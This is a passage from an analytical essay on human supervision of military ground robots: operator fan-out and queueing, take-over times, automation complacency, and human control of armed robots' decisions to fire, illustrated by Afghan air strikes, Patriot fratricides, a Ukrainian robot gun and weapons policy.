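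Switching between robots also takes time, because the operator has to work out the new robot's situation. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that this limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are, and they expect the effort to grow with the number of robots. If it adds 15 seconds to each 45-second intervention, the mean wait rises from 22 seconds to 39 with four robots, and from 83 to 156 with eight. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure this time separately, because they could tell from mouse clicks when a participant selected a drone but not when the participant understood its situation.

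Requests also differ in urgency. A robot stopped under trees can usually wait longer than one heading for a mine. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) warns that failing to attend to high-priority tasks in time can be catastrophic, so serving robots in the order their requests arrive is a poor rule for a dangerous mission.

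If the operator finishes the current job before switching, putting urgent requests first would cut their average wait only from 22 seconds to 17 with four robots, because most of the wait comes from the job already under way. With eight robots, it would cut the wait from 83 seconds to 35. To reduce the wait further, the operator has to leave the current robot immediately and work out that robot's situation again later.

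Software could choose the next robot for the operator to attend to, but its ranking has to reflect what matters on the mission. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of software that ranks robots by lack of progress. Such software could keep directing the operator to a robot with a broken wheel when the best choice is to abandon it.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested a more elaborate method on 100 simulated robots and on four real robot arms with two remote operators. The method ranks robots by whether they are stuck, how uncertain their control software is and how likely they are to fail. It also sets a minimum time for each intervention so that operators don't keep switching between robots. The best version achieved up to 8.8 times as much robot performance per unit of human effort as the comparison methods.

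That result doesn't carry over directly to supply runs, because the software was also using the operators' interventions to train the robots. Early in a session, it left stuck robots idle so that operators could spend their time on more instructive cases. This makes sense for a robot learning to walk in a simulator, but at the front, a stuck robot may be the first one an enemy drone finds.

### When every robot needs help at once

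The queue calculation's most serious weakness is that it treats the robots' problems as independent. Lost links and other problems can affect several robots on the same road at once, and an attack can hit them all within seconds.

Suppose an attack leaves four robots each needing 45 seconds of help at the same moment, and the operator is free. The first gets help immediately, and the others wait 45, 90 and 135 seconds. The mean wait is 68 seconds, about three times the usual average. With eight robots, the last waits 315 seconds. If it keeps moving at 1 metre per second, it travels 315 metres in that time.

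The average wait over a whole mission could look acceptable even if three robots burned while waiting. On a two-hour run, four robots would make about 79 ordinary requests. Four more requests from one attack would raise the mean wait only from 22 seconds to about 24 and add just three minutes to the operator's work.

For an attack, it makes more sense to ask how many robots the operator can reach in time. If a robot can survive for T seconds before help begins, the answer is:

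robots reached in time = T ÷ IT + 1, rounded down

This is the fan-out formula with survival time in place of neglect time. If the robots can survive for 60 seconds and each needs 45 seconds of help, the operator can reach only two in time, even if each robot could normally run alone for five minutes. Someone planning for attacks should use this number, although it leaves the operator with little to do at other times.

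Cummings and Mitchell's experiment offers some evidence that queues build up in bursts. In the hardest missions with the software that suggested schedules, most of the queueing time came from a few large queues late in the session, when several drones needed difficult new plans. Those participants had only four drones and were not under fire.

Sharing robots between operators shortens ordinary queues. If two operators each have four robots, the mean wait is 22 seconds. If they share all eight and whoever is free takes the next request, the mean wait falls to about 8 seconds, because a robot no longer waits for one operator while the other is free. But both operators then have to keep track of eight robots, so each intervention may take longer. Sharing doesn't help when all eight robots need attention at once, because each operator still has four to deal with and the last two robots wait 135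 seconds.

### Commands to a group

An operator can avoid some of these queues by giving one command to several robots. A "stop all" button can halt eight robots in a few seconds, while stopping each one separately could take minutes. This helps if the danger is ahead of them, but the robots then stand still until someone decides where each should go.

Group commands can also make fan-out look larger by changing what it counts. Olsen and Wood mention earlier systems in which a user directs several robots in formation. If an operator gives one command to a convoy of four robots, the operator is managing one group. The fan-out formula then gives the number of groups the operator can manage, and the neglect time must be the time until any robot in the group needs help.

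Grouping robots into convoys hardly increases the number one operator can serve if each robot's problems arise independently. If each robot needs help every 300 seconds on average, a convoy of four needs it every 75 seconds. At 45 seconds per intervention, the fan-out is 75 ÷ 45 + 1 = 2.7 convoys, so the operator can serve two full convoys, or eight robots. Managing the robots individually gave a fan-out of 7.7 robots.

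One operator can serve more robots when the robots can solve more problems within their group. For example, if the followers copy the leader's path around obstacles, the convoy might need help only every 200 seconds. The fan-out is then 5.4, so one operator could serve five convoys, or twenty robots. It would be true to say that one operator controls twenty robots, although the operator is dealing with five groups. But if an attack scatters the convoys, the operator has twenty separate robots to help.

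## Noticing a problem and stopping the robot in time

The queue calculation treats each intervention as a single block of time, such as 45 seconds. If the robot is still driving towards a ditch, the part of that block before it stops matters most. The operator spends most of that part noticing and understanding the problem, and the link usually adds less than a second.

### From the event to the stop

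After an event appears on the screen, the operator has to notice it, select the right robot, work out what is happening around it, decide what to do and send a command. Then the robot has to respond.

The link delays both the picture and the command. On the remotely driven car in Luxembourg, the picture took an average of 0.2 seconds to arrive and the command 0.3 seconds to take effect. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) gives a similar total for a one-tenth-scale model car, with 0.3 seconds for the picture and 0.1 for the command. The Luxembourg car's steering sometimes lagged by as much as 0.75 seconds, according to *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*.

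The operator also has to judge how far the vehicle will roll, without feeling it slow down. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), 57.9% of the remote drivers surveyed found braking challenging, their biggest difficulty. Beginners coped by slowing down and braking early, while some experienced drivers used a stopping distance drawn on the screen. A stopping distance could easily be added to a robot's display, but one calculated for dry gravel would be too short on wet mud.

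Selecting the robot takes no time if there is only one. With several, the operator has to know which robot is in trouble before clicking on it. Studies of car drivers don't measure this step because a driver has only one car.

### How long people need to take over

Most measurements of take-over come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then alert the driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines take-over time as the time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way.

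The review cites a 2019 analysis by Zhang and colleagues in which average take-over times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers in real cars were faster, averaging 1.14 seconds across 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported. Those drivers may have been watching the road more closely than people in a simulator who were reading or watching a film.

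An average also doesn't show how slow the slowest people are. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* describes a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which 26 people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when nothing was urgent. A robot at walking pace would travel between 2.6 and 36 metres in that time. People would presumably take control faster if they saw a ditch ahead, but the engineers' advice to design for the whole range still seems right.

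Drivers often act before they understand the situation. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people watched animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged the cars' relative speeds. Their placements improved with clip length up to about 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

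Lu and colleagues also cite a simulator study in which drivers looked up half a second after the alert and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds. In another, drivers needed at least 8 seconds' warning to spot a potential pedestrian hazard as accurately as if they had been driving all along. Other simulator research suggests that drivers can take 20 or even 40 seconds to regain fully steady control.

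A ground robot's operator can send a stop command quickly, because stopping requires little understanding, but should take longer before driving on. A supply robot's surroundings may be easier to grasp than motorway traffic, which moves much faster than the robot. But a driver sits inside the car and has usually seen some of the road already. Mutzenich (2022) points out in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* that remote operators often start with no awareness of the situation and a poorer picture, so they need to look for longer.

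More video doesn't necessarily shorten this step. In one of Mutzenich's experiments, adding a rear-view feed to the front camera worsened people's situational awareness. In another, people made faster and more accurate decisions about 360-degree driving videos with a headset than with an ordinary screen. A headset might help a soldier understand one robot's surroundings, but it would also hide the map and the other people in the shelter.

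In a test closer to a soldier's job, remote drivers supervised an automated vehicle (Newcastle University, 2024). When the vehicle needed them, those who had been reading reacted an average of 5.3 seconds later and took 4.2 seconds longer to make critical decisions. A long message from the drone pilot could distract a soldier in a shelter in much the same way.

### A worked example at walking pace

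Suppose a robot is driving at 5 kilometres per hour, or 1.4 metres per second, and slows by 2 metres per second every second when it brakes. The table compares two operators. One is watching the robot's feed and stops the robot at once. The other is reading a message and tries to understand the situation before stopping the robot.

| Step | Watching the feed | Reading a message | Where the time comes from |
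|---|---|---|---|
| Event appears on screen | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | Real car in Luxembourg |
| Operator notices | 1.0 s | 6.3 s | Assumed, plus 5.3 s from the remote-driving test |
| Operator selects the robot | 0 s | 0 s | There is only one |
| Operator rebuilds situational awareness | 0 s | 8.0 s | Driving simulator |
| Operator decides and sends the command | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | Assumed |
| Command takes effect | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | Real car in Luxembourg |
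| **Time before braking** | **2.5 s** | **15.8 s** | |
| Distance before braking | 3.5 m | 21.9 m | |
| Braking distance | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | |
| **Total distance** | **4.0 m** | **22.4 m** | |

When the operator is distracted, rebuilding situational awareness takes half the time needed to stop the robot, and noticing the problem takes another 40%. The link adds half a second, about 3% of the total, so with no link delay the robot would travel only 70 centimetres less before stopping.

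The 22 metres may be an overestimate, because the 5.3 seconds added from the Newcastle test may include some of the time people spent working out what was happening. Without the extra 5.3 seconds, the robot would travel 15 metres. But the participants in the car studies got an alert. If nothing prompts the operator to look up from the message, the robot could travel much further than 22 metres.

The distracted operator can stop the robot first and work out the situation afterwards. This removes the 8 seconds from the calculation and cuts the distance from 22 metres to about 11. It also causes more unnecessary halts, each of which leaves the robot standing in the open while the operator assesses the situation.

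*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) includes designs in which a remote operator can trigger emergency braking or another safe manoeuvre but can't otherwise influence the driving. Such a design would suit someone watching several robots, since they would need to understand each robot's situation only well enough to recognise danger. However, someone else would have to get each stopped robot moving again.

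### Ditches, mines and attack drones

A ditch doesn't move, so an operator who learns about it early has enough time to stop the robot. An operator who is watching can stop the robot one metre short of a metre-wide ditch if they recognise it from five metres away, where the robot's low camera shows only the top ten centimetres of the far wall. The distracted operator would have to recognise it from 22 metres away, where only about two centimetres of the far wall are visible. But if a drone has shown them the ditch by the time the robot is 50 metres from it, they have 36 seconds before the robot reaches it and can stop with 27 metres to spare.

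A warning can also come too early. Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers take over better with some spare time but worse if they get much more than they need. One reason is that an early alert can look like a false alarm. If software warns of a ditch 200 metres ahead, over two minutes away, the operator may look at the feed, see an open road and return to other work.

A mine leaves much less time. If it becomes visible two metres ahead, even an operator who is watching can't stop a robot moving at walking pace before it reaches the mine. The operator could stop it in time at about 2.7 kilometres per hour, but driving the whole route at that speed would nearly double the robot's time in the open, from 12 to 22 minutes per kilometre. Slower driving makes more sense on short stretches where the crew expects mines, but it doesn't help if the camera can't see them.

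The operator would also stop the robot too late to avoid a person who steps out three metres ahead. An onboard collision stop could prevent this accident. If the sensor and computer need 0.2 seconds to react, the robot stops within 80 centimetres, regardless of the link or what the operator is doing. *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) describes a related design in which a controller alters the remote driver's steering and speed commands to avoid collisions.

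Near the front, a collision stop would often trigger unnecessarily. A sensor that detects a person may also detect tall grass or a hanging branch, and the robot could end up stuck in the open. The operator needs an override, but someone who uses it for grass ten times a night may also use it when there is a person in the grass. A sensor that detects only objects in the robot's path may miss a ditch.

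An attack drone is much harder to deal with. If it flies at 72 kilometres per hour, or 20 metres per second, and appears on a screen when it is 100 metres from the robot, it arrives in five seconds. The operator who is watching could stop the robot in just over three seconds, but it would then be a stationary target. If there is cover 20 metres away, the robot needs 14 seconds to reach it, plus the operator's reaction time. The distracted operator would have to learn about the drone when it was more than 300 metres away just to start braking before it arrived.

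The operator has the best chance of saving the robot if they know about the drone before it attacks. Dream's operator had about an hour's warning near Kupiansk, but the robot's cargo still burned. Even a long warning helps only if the robot can hide or leave.

### Why people who only watch step in late

The example assumes the operator will look at the feed and recognise the problem. People are less likely to do so when a machine has been doing the work for them.

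In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants make navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from software, from none to full automation. When the software failed, people who had been using full automation took longer to decide than those who had been working by hand. The full-automation group had perceived the basic facts about as well but understood them less. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the switch from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

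A soldier who has watched a robot drive for an hour may know where it is but not why it took the left-hand track at a junction. Having the soldier choose or approve the route at each junction would probably keep them more involved. But the robot would then need attention at every junction, so the soldier could supervise fewer robots.

People also check a machine less often when it usually works, which researchers call complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants performed two flight tasks by hand while software monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures.

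The last result matters for planning a robot operator's job because the participants could see the failures but spent their attention on the tasks that needed their hands. In a shelter, radio calls and a second robot would divert the operator's attention in the same way.

In their review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that practice alone doesn't remove it. They concluded something similar about automation bias, which can also make people miss a problem because the software gave no alert.

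People who rely on automated alerts can miss many of the events that the alerts fail to flag. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, all participants did a simulated flight task with working instruments, and some also had software that alerted them to events. When the software failed to flag events, participants who had it missed about 40% of them. Participants without the software missed about 3% of the same events.

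Parasuraman and Manzey are pessimistic about training, which seems to conflict with the surveillance experiment in *Hybrid Security Systems*, where only untrained people made more mistakes with artificial intelligence than without it. Training may help people to reject bad alerts but not to look for problems when there is no alert. A robot crew's training should therefore include problems that the software doesn't flag.

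Several studies have found that better automation can make its rare failures harder to catch. In a 2007 study by Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo, people became worse at detecting failures as the system became more reliable. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people do worse when the automation failed.

Reliable automation can still be safer overall. Suppose a robot makes ten dangerous errors in 100 hours and its operator misses a fifth of them, so two go unnoticed. A more reliable robot makes one error in the same time, but its operator misses two-thirds of errors, so an average of 0.67 go unnoticed, about a third as many. The more reliable robot is the right choice, but the crew shouldn't count on the operator to catch its one error.

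Giving people back control for a while can keep them alert. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy, people monitored an automated task but did it by hand for ten minutes in the middle, and afterwards they caught more of the software's failures. A robot's operator could similarly drive part of a route by hand, but would have little attention to spare for another robot while driving.

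Scheduled check-ins, such as a ten-second look at each robot every minute, take less time than continuous watching. Ten seconds is within the range Lu and colleagues found people needed to grasp the layout of traffic. But a problem that starts just after a check can go unseen for 50 seconds, and in that time a robot at walking pace travels 69 metres. Check-ins are useful for catching a wrong turn or a draining battery, but they can't replace continuous watching where there may be a ditch.

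### Robots that halt when unsure

A robot can also stop and request help when its software has low confidence, so the operator doesn't have to notice the problem first. The robot then stays still during the 8 seconds or more that the operator needs to understand the situation.

Whether a robot requests help strongly affects what operators do. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) had 24 people monitor simulated automated vehicles and call a remote driver when a vehicle was stuck. Participants called a driver 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help, and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't. The 94% includes many ordinary stops where leaving the vehicle alone was correct, so it is not a miss rate. Still, the result suggests that a robot that fails to request help may not get any.

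An alert can also discourage people from stepping in. In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, the border around each vehicle's video normally turned amber after the vehicle had stood still for ten seconds. When the researchers left this alert out, participants stepped in more often, both when it was necessary and when it wasn't. The researchers had expected participants to miss more stuck vehicles without the alert. They suggest the amber border had reassured people that the vehicle's software had detected the situation.

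They therefore recommend confirming when a vehicle is behaving as expected and sending no message when the system is uncertain. This could reduce unnecessary interventions on a city street, but it would be dangerous for a ground robot at the front, because a lack of messages can also mean the link has failed. The robot's display should show whether it has halted as planned, halted because of uncertainty, or lost contact. However, according to Coventry University, operators found clear and timely information helpful but too many messages distracting.

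In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 participants each watch four recorded runs of a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. Participants could intervene once per run by placing a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers compared the timing of these interventions with the moment when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds.

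Novices stepped in earlier than the others, while experienced people gave the robot more time to free itself. Waiting seems to have worked, since the robot explored more ground after experienced participants intervened than it did by itself. It showed no such improvement after novices intervened, although they were about as confident as experts. The experienced group had only five people, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. Waiting also suits a tunnel better than an exposed road, where an extra ten seconds may give an enemy drone enough time to find the robot.

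Most participants preferred the robot to request help. But in one run, the robot's main error was to turn back into a tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a new one. It was still moving, and only a few people noticed and corrected the mistake. Having the robot stop when uncertain would not have helped unless its software had detected a problem. The same is true of a supply robot that takes the wrong road without detecting an error.

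A robot that halts too readily also causes delays. In San Francisco, Cruise's driverless taxis sometimes stopped at junctions and blocked traffic until a person helped. On a 10-kilometre supply run at walking pace, one unnecessary halt every 200 metres would mean 50 halts. At 20 seconds each, they would add about 17 minutes to a two-hour trip, even if the operator always answered at once. A crew could make the robot less cautious on an exposed stretch, but it would then be more likely to drive into something.

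### Handing the robot to a second operator

When a problem needs several minutes of driving, the first operator can hand the robot to someone else and return to watching the others. Some evidence suggests that combining the two jobs is difficult. *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports that people missed about a quarter more alerts and took a quarter longer to react when they both monitored and drove vehicles. However, the experiment had only 16 participants and also compared a physical control station with a virtual-reality copy, so the equipment may account for some of the difference.

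When a robot fails, software can choose which operator handles it. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes a method that matches each failure to an operator based on their skills, past performance and current workload. For example, it could assign a robot stuck in a ditch to the operator best at freeing one. But if the same expert handles every difficult failure, the others get less practice.

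The new operator also starts without knowing the situation. If they need ten seconds to understand it, a robot at walking pace will cover 14 metres, so the first operator should stop the robot before handing it over. The first operator should also describe anything the video doesn't show, such as a mine that another unit reported beside the road.

Two people can also send the same robot conflicting commands. In *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021), pairs of people directed nine small robots that moved objects. If both people gave a robot a destination, it followed the latest command. The researchers concluded that pairs work best when they can talk and also see each other's actions on their own screens.

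Patel and colleagues also describe earlier research in which operators did better with their own robots than with a shared pool, because sharing created a risk of conflicting goals. The queue calculation shows shorter waits for shared robots, but it doesn't account for this risk. It would be sensible for each operator to keep their own robots and hand one over only after the other person confirms that they have control.

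The second operator also has to be free at that moment. Keeping a trained soldier free for emergencies removes much of the staff saving from giving each operator more robots.

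## Supervising an armed robot's decision to fire

An operator who loses track of a supply robot can usually stop it and look around before going on. With an armed robot, the operator also has to decide whether to shoot at someone, often quickly and from video alone. They can't take back a mistaken shot, but holding fire is also risky because attackers may get through.

### Firing, approving and vetoing

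How much the operator has to do depends on how they share the decision with the software:

| Arrangement | What the robot does | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing | Carries and turns the gun | Finds the target, identifies it, aims and fires | The gun stays silent |
| Approval | Finds a target, tracks it and aims | Checks the target and approves the shot | The gun stays silent |
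| Veto | Finds a target, tracks it, aims and fires | Checks the target and stops the gun if it is wrong | The gun fires |

An operator who aims by hand has to allow for the delay in the link. With the delays of the remotely driven car in Luxembourg, a person running at 3 metres per second moves 60 centimetres before the picture arrives and another 90 centimetres before the command takes effect. Software on the robot can track the runner without this delay. The better Ukrainian turrets also correct for distance, wind and the target's movement, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers*.

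Software saves much less time on identification than on driving. A driver mainly needs to know whether the ground ahead is passable, but someone deciding whether to fire needs to know who the person on the screen is, whether they are wounded or surrendering, and who is behind them. The video may not show this. For example, the operator may learn only by radio that a friendly patrol is returning late by an unplanned route.

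Approval and veto can look alike on the screen, but they work differently when the operator is busy. Suppose checking a target takes 30 seconds and two robots each find one at the same moment. If the robots need approval to fire, the second waits an extra 30 seconds. The delay could mean losing the position, but the robot won't shoot the wrong person while it waits. If both robots instead fire after 40 seconds unless the operator objects, the second fires when the operator has spent only 10 seconds checking its target.

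If one soldier is to check every target fully, the time allowed for a veto has to grow with the number of robots. Checking four simultaneous targets would take two minutes, in which an attacker could run 360 metres. A commander is unlikely to accept such a long wait, because the main reason for choosing a veto over approval is speed.

### Why several robots become one

A robot that needs help with driving can often halt until the operator is free, but an operator can't leave an armed robot unattended during an engagement, because the target may surrender or a civilian may walk into the line of fire. Neglect time is therefore close to zero, and the fan-out formula gives about 0 ÷ IT + 1 = 1 robot, however short the interaction time (IT) is.

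The other robots still need help while the operator handles a firefight. If an operator supervises four robots that each need help every 300 seconds on average, and one gets into a three-minute firefight, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the other three will need help before the firefight ends. The operator could order those three to halt at the first shot, but they would then be standing still near a battle.

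Ukrainska Pravda reports that large armed robots can wait in position for days, detecting and tracking the enemy automatically, so one operator can control three to four sectors at once. This is plausible while nothing is happening, because the operator only has to respond to alerts. If attackers appear in two sectors at the same time, the operator has to choose which to deal with first.

### What the crews saw in Uruzgan and Kabul

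Taking more time and involving more people helps when deciding whether to fire, but US investigations of two air strikes in Afghanistan show that a whole group can misread the same video.

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province and killed as many as 23 civilians. A Predator drone had followed the vehicles for more than three hours. At least three people watched its video at an air base in Nevada: a pilot, a camera operator and an intelligence coordinator. A team of video analysts in Florida watched the same feed and sent the crew their observations. The commander of the US soldiers on the ground, who ordered the strike, depended on what these people reported.

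They saw men getting in and out of the vehicles, objects that might have been rifles, and people stopping to pray at dawn. The Nevada crew took the praying as a sign that the men were Taliban. When the analysts reported possible children, the camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. According to the transcript of the crew's conversations, which the *Los Angeles Times* published in 2011, the crew passed on a count of 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children. When asked how old the children were, the crew described them as adolescents or teenagers. The vehicles were in fact carrying women and young children, and had been driving away from the soldiers.

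Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the US military, blamed the Predator crew's inaccurate and unprofessional reporting, along with command posts that failed to pass on evidence that the vehicles were not a threat. The analysts had noticed the most important fact, but their report of it became weaker each time someone repeated it. A ground robot's operator who fires because of what a drone pilot reports depends on a similar chain of reports.

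The Kabul strike happened on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at the city's airport, when US forces were expecting another. They used drones to follow a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours because intelligence had linked such a car to the planned attack. They saw the driver visit several places and men load containers into the car, and concluded that the car held explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and a *New York Times* investigation found that the containers held water. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

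Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people about the strike, including 22 who were directly involved. Not all 22 were necessarily watching the video, but this was clearly not a case of one overloaded operator. Said found that the video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though he said a viewer would have had to be looking for the child to notice. He attributed the strike to breakdowns in communication and to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

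Both strikes are notorious failures, so they can't show how often such crews are wrong. Adding watchers had some value, since the analysts in Florida did see the children. But these crews had hours to study one target. A soldier approving targets for several robots would have far less time, fewer colleagues and often a worse picture.

Said's recommendations for countering confirmation bias include assigning a member of the strike team to challenge its assumptions. For a robot crew, this could be a second person who sees the video but has not heard the first person's interpretation. That would make the decision safer but would require another trained soldier.

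### Patriot and the short time for a veto

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects and classifies aircraft and missiles. Its crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically unless they intervene. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

In March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the software. It also concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

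In April 2003, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 after the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, a commander ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. In effect, the crew could veto the launch but didn't realise they needed to.

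A crew would hurry because a missile flying at 1 kilometre per second covers 30 kilometres in half a minute. If the crew spends 20 of those 30 seconds asking another unit whether it has an aircraft in the area, 10 seconds remain for the decision and the launch.

Most of what flew over Iraq, however, was friendly. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms in addition to the nine correct detections, so nearly a third of the targets it proposed would be friendly. The board recommended more human oversight of the system's major actions.

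A machine gun's operator has more time to decide when the target is infantry than a missile defence operator has against a missile. A soldier who starts running towards the robot from 600 metres away needs more than three minutes to reach it. The soldier may disappear behind a wall in three seconds, so an operator who checks slowly can still miss the chance to fire, but that is usually less serious than failing to stop a missile. The case for a veto-only machine gun is therefore much weaker than the case for a veto-only missile defence. It is stronger for a gun that shoots down attack drones, which can arrive within seconds of appearing on the screen.

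### The robot that held a position for 45 days

In 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade put an armed robot at a crossroads in place of an infantry team. The brigade's NC13 company operated the robot, a Droid TW 12.7 tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025) reports a claim by the brigade's parent corps, the 3rd Army Corps, that the robot suppressed every attempt to break through for 45 consecutive days, with no Ukrainian losses.

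In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a corps spokesperson said that drones overhead watched the area continuously and reported enemy movement. Once someone had confirmed a threat, the robot's operator received a signal and fired. By this account, the operator fired every shot, but other people had often found and confirmed the target, as in Uruzgan.

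The robot's own software could help with detection. It uses a wide-angle camera, a narrow one and a thermal one, according to BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*. One of its two modes flags any movement, and the other can detect enemy soldiers more than 600 metres away. Makar, the commander of NC13, told Ukrainska Pravda that once the operator sets a sector, the turret patrols it by itself, tracks anything that moves or gives off heat, and alerts the operator.

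Detecting a soldier at 600 metres is much easier than telling which side they are on. Through a 60-degree lens, a standing person at that distance is about three pixels tall in a picture 1,280 pixels wide. Through a 5-degree lens, they are about 42 pixels tall, just above the 40 pixels that the Australian guideline for security cameras sets for detecting a person. Recognising a uniform takes considerably more detail. The mode for enemy soldiers may therefore be less reliable at long range than it sounds, and its mistakes would matter most when friendly troops are nearby.

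It can be hard to tell whether the operator or the robot is choosing the target. Makar describes a grenade-launcher turret that can store 10 to 15 targets. If the operator marks the edges of a wood with infantry moving inside, it will "independently engage targets across that zone in a zigzag pattern". This probably means that the turret spreads grenades over the area the operator has chosen, since a zigzag is a way of covering ground. The operator would then have decided where to fire without being able to check everyone in the wood. But it could also mean that the turret picks out individual soldiers.

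The robot that "held for 45 days" worked in shifts and did not stand guard continuously. According to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, it drove forward each day and withdrew to a covered place each evening. Makar told Ukrainska Pravda that a Browning-armed robot, apparently the same one, went on duty "nearly every day" at a former infantry position. In an interview relayed by Charter97 (2026), he said that the crew serviced the robot every two days, which took about four hours at first and two after the company bought more batteries.

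Accounts also differ on the operator's distance and the date. The corps spokesperson said the operator was about 10 kilometres away and the operation took place in the summer. Washington Monthly, whose reporter visited the company, puts the operators 4 kilometres behind the line and the operation at the end of the year. The summer date is more credible. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* (2025) reported the full month and a half by 20 November, so the operation must have begun by early October. The distances might refer to different shelters.

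The main facts come only from the military company that used the robot, its corps, or DevDroid, which makes the robot and sells it for $26,000 to $29,000. The claim that a remote gun took over an infantry position is credible, since the commander freely described its breaks and battery problems. The claim that it stopped every attack is weaker, because no independent observer seems to have counted the attacks, and the company would have no record of a Russian patrol that slipped past unseen.

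Even if every claim is true, this was one gun with its own operator, a drone crew overhead and people to service it. It is good evidence that an operator can fight from a shelter, but doesn't show that the same operator could have fought with two guns. The company doesn't seem to want the software to fire. Its deputy commander told Washington Monthly that "only a man can pull the trigger."

### What the rules require of the human

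The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out American policy. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Garamone (2023) reported for the department in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that those who authorise or operate these weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

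The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if software finds possible targets and points them out. A robot that needs an operator's approval to fire is therefore semi-autonomous. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself is autonomous, even if an operator can override it. This category includes robots whose operators can only veto a shot, so the gun could fire while the operator is looking elsewhere. Autonomous weapons generally need a senior review before development and again before use, with exceptions that include some supervised systems for defending bases against sudden attacks by missiles and other equipment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse the two categories.

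This version may soon be replaced. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text seems to be public yet.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter rules, and since 2021 has called on states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on what kinds of target they attack and on where, for how long and on what scale armies use them. It also wants a human supervisor who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time. Under these rules, a machine gun that shoots at soldiers unless someone vetoes it would be illegal. A gun that waits for a person to approve each target could remain legal if the approval is a real decision.

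States have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Their expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, includes a clause on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The wording had changed to "control and human judgment" by the time the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece accepted the new wording because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

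The group's members still disagree about what this control involves. The chair had earlier asked whether people could exercise it indirectly, before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If so, one person could set up many guns in the morning and count as controlling them all day. Turkey said the text does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript of its statement.

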